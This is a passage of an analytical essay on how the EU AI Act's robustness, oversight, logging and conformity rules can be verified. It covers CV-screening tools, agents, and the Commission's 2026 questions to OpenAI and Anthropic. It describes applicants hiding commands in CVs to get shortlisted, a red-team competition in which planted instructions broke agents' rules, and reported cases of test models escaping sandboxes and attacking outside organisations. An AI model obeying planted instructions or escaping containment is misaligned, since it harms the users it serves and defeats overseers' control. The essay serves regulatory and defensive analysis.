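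The difference could matter for the job applicant who hides text in her CV, since she may not count as an "unauthorised" third party. If robustness also covers manipulation by users, the provider would have to deal with the hidden text whether or not she was authorised to use the system.

Article 15(5) says systems must be "resilient" to attack. Resilience must be a matter of degree, because the Act, as Nolte and colleagues point out, accepts some residual risk, so the question is again what level is "appropriate". Hardly any image classifier could comply if every attack had to fail, since even RobustBench's best model for CIFAR-10 fails on a quarter of the pictures. The unqualified wording still makes it harder for a provider to argue that it could ignore attacks altogether.

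The appropriate level of robustness depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. In a field with good benchmarks, the state of the art could set a rough minimum. If comparable systems reached 70% robust accuracy within the same limit, a provider with 30% would have to explain a large gap. RobustBench ranks image classifiers, so it offers no such minimum for a tool that screens CVs. Even with a minimum, a provider could defend a lower robustness score as a trade-off for better accuracy, since Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both.

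The provider also chooses the metric. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks whatever measure makes its system look good. In Cohen and colleagues' results, the same method certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at one radius and 12% at another, and both figures were correct. A provider could make its product seem much more robust by reporting only the first.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives providers guiding questions for complying with the Act, including which numerical threshold counts as "appropriate" robustness. Answering this question at least puts a threshold in writing, though the provider still chooses it.

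Under self-assessment, a provider could probably pass by choosing an easy threat model, unless a harmonised standard rules that model out. The draft cybersecurity standard would require the provider to declare its assumptions about the attacker. The instructions for use should also give buyers some warning, since they must cover robustness metrics and their limitations, according to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024). A supermarket chain that read "tested against random typing errors" would know that nobody had tested the CV tool against dishonest applicants.

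An authority can also compare the attacker the provider assumed with the people who have a reason to deceive the tool. Job applicants write their own CVs, so the provider of a screening tool can't reasonably assume that they won't manipulate the text. It may reasonably assume that they can't see the tool's scores, unless anyone can open a trial account and upload CVs until one scores well. The authority could give independent testers the same access as an ordinary applicant and a fixed number of working days. If they easily get unqualified candidates shortlisted, the provider will find it hard to defend the tool's level of resilience, even if its own tests found no problems. If they fail, the authority has learned only that those testers couldn't do it in that time.

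Under *Recital 77* of the EU AI Act, a provider whose high-risk system also falls under the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products can demonstrate the system's cybersecurity by meeting those rules instead. Under the recital, the assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks, but no level of resistance to them is set there either.

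## Whether the tests carry over to language models and agents

Developers increasingly build CV tools on large language models, which write text instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, a CV tool typically extracts the details from each CV, converts them into a form it can compare with the job description, scores and ranks the applicants, and passes a shortlist to a recruiter. A language model can do several of these steps or produce the score directly. Using a language model makes the tool harder to test because the standard measures of robustness rely on features of classifiers that language models lack.

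### Outputs, wording and instructions

A tester can easily see whether a classifier's answer has changed. This is harder with a language model, which can express one verdict in many ways and usually picks its words partly at random, so the same CV can produce two different assessments. Testers can at least compare scores if the tool gives each applicant one, but if it writes summaries, somebody has to judge whether two of them mean the same thing.

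People are slow at this, so testers often use a second language model as the judge, and its mistakes can distort the result badly. Suppose the judge flags 90% of misleading summaries but also 5% of good ones. If 1% of the summaries are misleading, the judge will flag almost 6% of all summaries (0.9% + 4.95%). A tester who knows both of the judge's error rates can calculate the true figure, but she needs people to check a sample by hand to learn those rates.

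Changes of wording also have no natural measure of size. Adding a "not" can change a text's meaning more than rewording all of it, so a limit on the number of altered words is a poor basis for an attack test or a certificate.

The biggest difference is that a language model follows instructions, and the data it reads can contain some of them. The model receives the provider's instructions, the job description and the CV as one stream of text. Developers train models to give priority to the provider's instructions, but this learned tendency can fail. An applicant's hidden text could only add to the count in an older tool that matched keywords, but in a tool built on a language model, a hidden sentence telling it to rank the applicant first might work as a command.

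Limiting the size of the change doesn't help here, since the applicant could hide a whole page. The tool should respond to a new qualification but disregard a command, so the tester has to specify which additions count as qualifications and which as commands.

### Counting successful attacks

A tester can still run a useful experiment on a CV tool by submitting each CV with and without a hidden instruction and counting how often a rejected applicant moves onto the shortlist. She also needs to submit the unaltered CVs twice, because some verdicts will change by chance. If 4% of rejected applicants get through on the second run and 7% get through with the hidden text, the attack accounts for only three percentage points. She needs about 900 CVs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Software can process that many in an afternoon, though it would be a large study for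 human overseers.

The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A job applicant may get only one attempt per vacancy, but someone sending emails to an AI assistant can make many. Even if a tester makes 300 attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, and that limit applies only to the kinds of attack the tester tried.

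*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a large public competition in which participants tried to make 22 AI agents break the rules of their deployment in 44 realistic scenarios, mainly by planting instructions. Of 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. At this rate, an attacker would have a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts and a 97% chance in 100. When the researchers turned the successful attacks into a benchmark, nearly all the models they tested broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

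Developers have since replaced those models, so the rates are not a guide to current products. But a provider that reported only "3% of attacks succeeded" would still give buyers the wrong impression. Zou and colleagues also found that a model's size and general ability did little to predict how well it resisted attacks, so a buyer can't infer robustness from a model's scores on other tasks. As with image classifiers, published defences for language models have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

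Resistance to misuse, where the user herself asks for something harmful, needs a different measure. Testers usually report the share of harmful requests that the model answers. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on this measure, so they should also report how many harmless requests it refuses.

### What the law asks of the model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks and which other companies can build into their own systems. The strictest duties, in Article 55, apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

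According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), providers must also evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

These duties resemble those in Article 15 but have a different purpose. Adversarial testing under Article 55 is meant to find systemic risks, such as a model helping a user with a biological weapon. A model could refuse every request for such help and still obey a hidden command in a CV. Cybersecurity under Article 55 means protecting the model and the machines it runs on. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the concern was that people or AI might steal the model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

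The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and dates from July 2025, goes into more detail. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers who don't sign it can comply with its three chapters in another way. The safety and security chapter commits signatories to state-of-the-art evaluations. Testers must try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities with methods at least as good as those a realistic attacker would use, so the test includes a threat model. But signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

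The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the provider can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could apply often while qualified evaluators are scarce. The European Commission considers evaluators' independence and qualifications critical to the arrangement's credibility and has consulted experts on what to require. Outside evaluation is still better than self-assessment, because developers tend to overestimate their own systems.

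### From a model to a high-risk system

Articles 14 and 15 apply to a general-purpose model only once it becomes part of a high-risk system. Neither article applies when an applicant uses a chatbot to write her cover letter. But if a software firm builds the same model into a tool that screens CVs, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must show that the whole tool meets both articles. A company that supplies both the model and the tool has the duties of a model provider as well as those of a system provider.

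The recruitment researchers, who worked with developers and compliance staff at an Italian bank, found this division difficult for the software firm, which is responsible for compliance but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The firm can test how its tool responds to commands planted in CVs, but it can't check whether somebody poisoned the model's training data, which Article 15(5) also covers. If the developer updates the model, the firm's test results may no longer apply, even if the firm has changed nothing. This also affects the recruiter, who is unlikely to understand the tool's limitations better than the firm that sold it.

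In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to turn the Act into benchmarks for language models. They translated the Act's broad wording into measurable technical requirements, matched these with existing benchmarks, and tested 12 well-known models on the resulting suite. The models fell short especially on robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. The researchers also found gaps in the benchmarks.

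COMPL-AI meets half of the definition of a verifiable criterion. Two assessors who run its test suite on the same model should get nearly the same scores, but the Act doesn't specify which score is a failure. The suite also tests models, whereas Article 15 applies to systems. A CV tool could be safe with a model that scores only moderately if it strips out hidden text before the model reads it, or unsafe with a model that scores well if it lets the model send rejection emails unchecked.

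Later work has mostly moved away from scores. Buscemi and colleagues' scheme consists largely of controls, and the recruitment researchers' toolkit is a set of guiding questions that leaves quantitative evaluation for future work. Questions can cover the whole system and the people around it, which benchmarks for models can't, but a bad system is less likely to fail a set of questions than a benchmark.

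### Agents that act faster than people can review

The Act's oversight rules assume that a person can look at an output and decide what to do about it. An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal, and there may be no convenient point at which a person can review them and step in.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles the correspondence of a university research leader. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines requests, processing dozens of items an hour. If it handles 40 in an hour and she spends 90 seconds checking each one, the checking takes the full hour, and she might as well answer the messages herself.

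Reviewing a summary at the end of the week takes less time but may come too late. In one version of the example, the agent declines some meetings, each for a sound reason, but most of the people it turns away that week are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She considers supervising students one of her main duties and would have objected, but no single refusal would have alerted her. The Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment had a similar problem, since the discrimination appeared only across thousands of choices.

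Baum and colleagues propose adding "anticipatory" oversight, which takes place before the agent acts. The person responsible writes what they call a normative agenda, with four kinds of content:

- the purposes the agent should pursue, and which come first when they conflict;
- the limits on what it may do, including which tools and data it may use and whom it may contact;
- the values and commitments it should weigh when no rule settles the case;
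- the triggers for handing a decision back to a person, such as high stakes, an unfamiliar situation or signs of drift over many actions.

The agent then works within the agenda, and afterwards the person inspects what it did, corrects the agenda and starts again. Baum and colleagues draw on a long-standing account of supervising automated machinery, in which the supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. Monitoring is the least practical of these tasks when supervising agents, so the proposal shifts much of the work to planning and teaching beforehand and to learning afterwards. A person still intervenes during the work when a trigger prompts it.

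Writing an agenda doesn't make the agent follow it, so Baum and colleagues rely on three kinds of mechanism: training that makes the agent responsive to the agenda, restrictions inside the agent's decision process, and outside barriers such as limits on network access. They accept that if no available mechanism can make the agent responsive, the agenda is only a statement of intent.

### Whether approval in advance is oversight

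Baum and colleagues consider their proposal arguably in line with Article 14. It fits well with Article 14(3), which ties oversight measures to a system's autonomy and context, and with Article 14(4)(d), since a trigger that hands decisions back gives the overseer the required chance to override them. But Article 14(1) requires effective oversight while the system is in use. Baum and colleagues treat writing the agenda, running the agent and inspecting the results as three phases of use. A stricter reader could reply that the agenda is part of the design, and that nobody oversees the run until a trigger fires.

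Another objection, which Baum and colleagues discuss themselves, is that the proposal creates an illusion of control. A manager who signs a ten-page agenda may feel in charge of an agent whose behaviour she couldn't predict. She may be no more of an overseer than the recruiter who clicks "approve" without reading, except that she approves once rather than repeatedly. The agenda will also have gaps, because people can't list all their commitments in advance. Baum and colleagues expect inspection to reveal the gaps, but this works only if she can detect the resulting harm and it isn't too serious to learn from.

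I would not reject anticipatory oversight on this ground, since the alternatives may be worse.

The objection is serious, but an assessor can test how far it applies to a particular agent. Baum and colleagues borrow a definition under which a system "tracks" a reason only if its behaviour would change if the reason did. An assessor could run the agent twice on the same inbox in a test environment, once with an instruction to prioritise students and once without. If the agent declines the same meetings both times, that part of the agenda has no effect.

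She could also plant cases that should set off a trigger. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions would be harmful, and the triggers catch 80% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. The overseer then reviews 65 actions instead of 1,000, and 16 of them are harmful. If the overseer stops 70% of those 16, about 11 harmful actions are prevented and about nine get through. Looser triggers would catch more harmful actions but leave the overseer less time for each case.

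For agents, tests of oversight have to include tests of robustness. Anyone can email the research leader's agent, and a message with planted instructions might cause it to forward an unpublished manuscript or skip a trigger. An outside barrier that stops the agent from sending attachments is much easier to verify than a trained tendency not to send them, because the assessor can simply try it.

The law does not yet deal specifically with any of this. In guidance from before the 2026 amendments, the European Commission called its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary", though it had invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security. A provider may have to justify relying on an agenda under the draft oversight standard's clause on the "technical infeasibility" of real-time intervention.

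### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first enforcement under the Act's rules for general-purpose models concerns agents that escaped from tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

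According to ASIS International, the Code of Practice requires providers to put sandboxes, or isolated testing environments, around models to reduce the risk that they copy themselves out. An assessor could have confirmed that a sandbox existed without learning whether it could contain the model. The escapes tested that unintentionally.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for models with systemic risk. Euractiv reports that the Commission asked about security, outside evaluators' access to models, and how developers monitor use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

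On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

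A second round followed in November, to which the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

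Asking a company to report every containment breach is better than asking whether it has a containment policy, because the count could reflect badly on the company. But a company can report only the breaches it notices, and it may notice fewer if models are becoming harder to monitor. A low count could therefore mean good containment or poor monitoring, just as a low override rate could mean an accurate system or an inattentive reviewer. The Commission has declined to disclose the count, so the public can't assess it.

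Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself instead of relying on the companies' answers. According to ai-act-law.eu, it can do this when the information it has gathered is insufficient or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Article 92* adds that the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The detailed rules for such evaluations took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

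It is less clear whether the Commission has enough people for this. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. According to The Irish Times (2026), the Commission has also hired outside specialists, including the model-testing organisation METR, to help spot signs of models evading human oversight. In an open letter described by Uuk, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

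By early December, the Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. Neither company has been found in breach.

If it finds one, the fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to 黃's *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (2026).

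The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research, testing and development. 黃 reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks the Act clearly doesn't apply to these activities. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened here because Hugging Face has European customers. If Scannell is right, the Commission may have little power over the stage when both companies lost control of their models.

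## Whether records can show who was responsible

By questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission can learn only what they recorded when their models escaped. The Act also relies on records for high-risk systems, and these records are most of what it retains of accountability, the last of the seven requirements of 2019. An authority could test accountability directly by choosing a decision that harmed somebody, giving the records to two inspectors separately, and checking whether both name the same person as responsible. The Act requires many of the records the inspectors would need, but not the test itself.

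### From one principle to six duties

In the Guidelines, accountability included auditability, reporting of harm, and redress. The Act divides these among several articles. An inspector can check part of each duty by looking it up, but she has to judge the rest.

| Part of accountability | Duty in the Act | Checked by inspection | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditability | Article 11, technical documentation | It exists and covers the listed items | Whether it demonstrates compliance |
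| Auditability | Article 12, automatic logs | The system writes a log | Whether the log captures the relevant events |
| Auditability | Article 26(6), log-keeping by deployers | The logs go back six months | Whether the system's purpose calls for longer |
| Reporting of harm | Article 72, monitoring after sale | The provider has a plan and collects data | Whether the data would reveal a problem |
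| Reporting of harm | Article 73, incident reports | The report arrived on time | Whether the incident was serious and the system caused it |
| Redress | Article 86, right to an explanation | The deployer replied | Whether the reply is "clear and meaningful" |

Most of the checks in the third column are controls, but an inspector can make some of them harder to pass. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, observes that most mid-sized companies have a retention policy but often lack proof that it covers the AI system and that somebody knows how to retrieve the logs. The inspector could therefore ask for the log of one particular decision from five months ago and see whether the company can produce it.

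The duties may start on different dates. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the 2026 postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 11, 12 and 26. The other three articles in the table are in Chapter IX, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reports. But Section 1 of Chapter III also contains the rule that defines a high-risk system, so a provider could argue that until this rule applies, it has no high-risk systems and nothing to report.

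### What goes into a log

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes, all concerning the system: identifying risks and substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring after sale, and the deployer's monitoring in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a result. A credit-scoring tool could therefore comply with the article without recording which clerk approved a refusal.

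Engineers read the article in much the same way. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* maps it to logs of the model's inputs and outputs, the history of training experiments, the versions of data sets, and the steps that produced the model. With these records, an engineer could trace a bad score to the training data but would learn nothing about the person who accepted the score.

CEN-CENELEC sent the draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, to its national members for comment in May 2026. Its clauses on events to log cover hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring. Like the Act, the draft treats biometric identification separately, and only there does it have a clause on the "natural persons involved in review". For other systems, a record of overrides would fit best under the deployer's monitoring. Other clauses cover continually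 reassessing which events to log, storing and retaining the logs, and protecting them. An inspector could test the protection by trying to alter an entry.

The European draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of its technical content. The international standard supplies the specification, and the European one fits it to the Act and maps it to the legal requirements (Smith 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). In June 2026 the international standard was a final draft and the European one was out for comment. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging capabilities and an information model, a common structure for describing events. Such a structure could link an output to the person who reviewed it and to the decision that followed, but outside biometrics, neither Article 12 nor the clause titles of the European draft call for that link.

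### A refusal approved in four seconds

Suppose a bank's log contains more than the Act requires. It records that at 14:03:10 version 4.2 of the credit model scored an application 412 and recommended refusal, and that user K17 confirmed this four seconds later. The applicant complains, and an inspector opens the log.

| Question | Answer from the log | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Who confirmed the refusal? | Account K17 | Proof that only one clerk uses the account |
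| When? | Four seconds after the score appeared | The time at which she opened the file |
| Which output did she confirm? | A score of 412 from version 4.2 | A copy of what was on her screen |
| Did she understand it? | None | Reasons she wrote at the time; her results with planted errors |
| Was she free to refuse? | None | Her permissions at that moment; what happened to colleagues who overrode scores |

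An adult reads about four words a second, so the clerk could have read only about 16 words in the four seconds after the score appeared. But she might have spent ten minutes on the file beforehand and formed her own view before seeing the score, in which case the short interval would reflect well on her. Without knowing when she opened the file, the inspector can't tell whether she reviewed it carefully or not at all.

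Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, explains in general terms why a complete log can still leave a legal question open. A record E is enough to answer a yes-or-no question D only if some procedure f gives the right answer, f(E), in every case the question covers. Two banks could have logs with the same entry for K17, even though clerks at one may overrule any score and clerks at the other need a manager's permission, which they never get. Any procedure that uses only the log must give the same answer for both banks, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more entries of the same kind would not help, and neither would proving that nobody had tampered with them.

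According to Janssen, the record also needs "typing" and a "relation". Typing assigns an event to a legal category, for instance by marking the click as a human review of a credit decision rather than a routine confirmation. A relation connects the event to whatever the answer depends on, which for the clerk is her authority and the time she had to intervene. If the bank posts its refusals at midnight and lets clerks reopen a case until then, she had almost ten hours, rather than four seconds, to change her mind.

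Janssen's other main example concerns two AI agents in one company. The first may read confidential papers about a merger, and the second may send messages to the trading desk. Each action is permitted, so a log of the actions contains no violation. But the barrier between the agents has failed if the second one's messages included information the first one read, and only a record of where the information came from can show whether they did.

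The argument is sound but nearly true by definition, because Janssen assumes a bare log that omits authority, origin and legal category. Real logs may contain more, and experienced auditors may fill gaps from context. Janssen has planned an experiment to test this but has no results yet. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions, one using a bare log, one using a log that also records where information came from, and one using a log with both additions. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be wrong or trivial. Janssen also considers it contestable that a log could satisfy Article 12 and still fail to support oversight under Article 14, although the wording of Article 12 makes this plausible.

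Even a record with both additions would not fully settle the clerk's case. The system can record what she was permitted to do, but not that she feared a bad appraisal. Janssen's criterion covers facts about events, not whether she understood the score, and he warns that a record can meet the criterion and still be false.

Some of the missing evidence also can't be recovered later. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a Commission-hosted forum, Phiri (2026) asks whether a hospital could still show, six months after a doctor overrode an AI recommendation, what she saw and whether she could have intervened. Royce Priem replies that these facts exist only at the moment of the decision, so they are lost unless the system records them then. Phiri has a record-keeping framework to promote, but Priem's point also applies to the bank, where nobody may be able to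 reproduce the clerk's screen after a software update.

The AI system's log also omits evidence of a manager's responsibility. If a manager set a target of 600 files a day, the clerk had 45 seconds for each in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, and the manager bears much of the responsibility. That target will be in a staffing plan or an email, so an inspector who worked from the log alone would blame K17 instead. Green expects human oversight policies to encourage this kind of blame. IAPP's list of evidence is better because it includes not only the named reviewer but also her decision authority, the trigger for intervening and the route for escalating a case.

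The log may be enough to answer a different legal question, whether the bank "draws strongly" on the score under the SCHUFA judgment. If the log shows that clerks confirm nearly every low score within seconds, a court could find that the bank does, regardless of what any clerk was thinking.

### What the applicant and the authority learn

The refused applicant doesn't have the log, but she can ask the bank for an explanation. *Article 86* of the AI Act (European Commission) covers decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium),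 points out that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or sue.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that this may limit the article's practical effect, because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. But Article 86 also applies when a person really makes the decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover, so a bank can't easily avoid both rights by changing how it describes its clerk's role.

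An inspector can check the bank's explanation against the log. If the bank wrote that an employee had assessed the application individually, but the log shows that the employee confirmed the result in four seconds and had not opened the file earlier, the explanation is misleading. This check is possible only while the log exists, so an applicant who complains in the eighth month may be too late. How long banks must keep logs depends partly on financial services law. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, banks keep the logs with the documents required by that law, and they fulfil the Act's monitoring duty by following that law's governance rules.

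Providers are meant to report serious incidents to the authorities even if nobody complains. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider at most 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of a serious incident, 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to act. An inspector can easily check these deadlines after establishing when the provider or deployer became aware of the incident, but a provider that monitors badly may never become aware of it.

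The clerk's mistake would probably not have to be reported. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a wrongly refused loan as an example of harm that an AI system causes indirectly. But it requires reports of interference with fundamental rights only when the interference is significant and "on a large scale", such as when a credit system excludes people with names from a certain region. A single refusal would not reveal such a pattern. The threshold matters more in finance than elsewhere because, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes, only incidents involving fundamental rights require an extra report under the Act there.

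The draft also excludes incidents due to users' "unexpected errors", which a provider might use to blame the clerk. This defence would be weak, because a provider can hardly call automation bias unexpected when Article 14 names it.

After reporting an incident, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission's draft counts changes to log files as such alterations. A separate reporting duty covers general-purpose models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

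### Liability and the incentive to keep evidence

A company that expects an inspection may keep only the records the Act requires, but the prospect of a lawsuit can give it a reason to keep more. The EU's new product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. A manufacturer must pay for damage from a defective product even if nobody was at fault, but the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

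If an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient the wrong dose and she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It also presumes a defect if she shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, once she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, but it will usually want good logs to do so.

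Without these rules, a manufacturer could gain from keeping poor records, because the patient could not prove her case. Under the rules, a manufacturer that withholds evidence has this counted against it. It only has to disclose evidence "at its disposal", which excludes logs it never made, but the directive's recitals partly address this by extending the presumption of defect to products that lack legally required means of logging. Article 12 will require such means, but for regulated products only from August 2028, almost 20 months after the liability rules take effect.

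The time limits for suing are another reason to keep logs for longer than the Act's minimum. The patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity. The manufacturer remains liable for ten years after the sale, or up to 25 if an injury was slow to appear. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months may destroy evidence that either side needs. The disclosure rule applies to the hospital only if it is a defendant.

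None of this helps the refused loan applicant. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, and it is aimed at manufacturers rather than at banks that use their products. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive to help people sue over harm caused by someone's fault in developing or using AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The applicant would have to rely on data protection law or national rules. The new incentive to keep evidence is therefore strong for insulin pumps and surgical robots but weak for hiring and credit.

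### Responsibility inside model providers

For the largest AI models, the Code of Practice addresses responsibility more directly by requiring signatories to decide in advance who is responsible for which risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and offers a detailed checklist. Providers must allocate four responsibilities. In a typical company, a board committee would be responsible for risk oversight, senior managers for ownership of the risks from particular models, a risk officer for risk support and monitoring, and internal auditors for risk assurance.

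An inspector can confirm that each responsibility is assigned to a named person and that these people received the staff, money, information and computing power that the Code also requires. The inspector has to use judgement to decide whether those resources are "appropriate" and whether the risk culture is healthy, as the Code demands.

A chart of responsibilities shows who should have made a decision, but someone else may have made it. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that safety claims rest on choices such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires providers to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. An inspector could then take one such choice, for example the decision to end a model's safety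 tests on a certain day, and ask who made it, what results that person had seen, and who had the power to object. If the company's records didn't answer these questions, the names of its four officers would reveal little about who was responsible for the choice.

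## Who sets the pass mark and who checks it

For most high-risk systems, the company that decides when to stop testing also decides whether the results are good enough. The AI Act calls this judgement a conformity assessment, defined in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy as "the process of demonstrating whether" a system meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. Article 43 determines who must carry out the assessment.

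### Three routes to the market

The provider of a CV tool or a credit-scoring system assesses it alone. Under Annex VI of the Act, the provider checks its quality management, reviews its technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, and nobody outside the company has to see the system first. Article 9(8) also lets the provider choose the thresholds, so the same company can set the pass mark, run the test and grade the result.

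The legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but not with risks of this kind (Recital 125 of the Act). The Commission can extend outside assessment to other listed uses later. This order is defensible, but it means that some of the hardest harms to measure, such as unfair rejections, get the least outside scrutiny before sale.

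According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, only biometric systems among the listed uses can currently need an outside assessor. These include systems for remote identification, sorting people by biometric features, and emotion recognition. The provider may still assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, technical rules that the Commission can issue. If the standards don't exist, or the provider has followed only part of them, it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated for this work. When the customer is a police, migration or asylum authority, a public supervisor, usually the data protection authority, takes the notified body's place.

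An AI-controlled insulin pump goes through the assessment that medical device law already requires, and the assessor also checks it against the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer can use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

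For biometric systems and some products, following a standard also lets the company avoid an outside assessment. A company that sells face recognition can't avoid one as long as there is neither a robustness standard nor a common specification.

Even an outside assessment doesn't have to include a test. Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the technical documentation, with access to the training and test data, and can ask for more evidence. It must run its own tests only if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, so it may approve a system without ever testing its resistance to attack or watching an overseer at work. The provider also pays the notified body, which creates the temptation that Laux wanted to reduce by limiting auditors' terms.

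Providers may also have trouble finding a notified body, because the European Union's lawmakers admit that member states were late in setting up their assessment frameworks. The Digital Omnibus lets organisations that already certify medical devices, lifts or toys assess the AI in those products before being designated under the AI Act, if an authority has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, this arrangement lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end six months before the duties for regulated products begin. The article sets only a deadline for applying, so it is unclear whether a certifier still waiting for an answer in August 2028 could assess the AI in these products.

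Each notified body is designated for particular types of AI. A new annex has separate codes for systems that process images, for generative AI, and for emerging technologies "including Agentic AI", so a body designated for X-ray software can't assess an agent under that designation.

### After the sale

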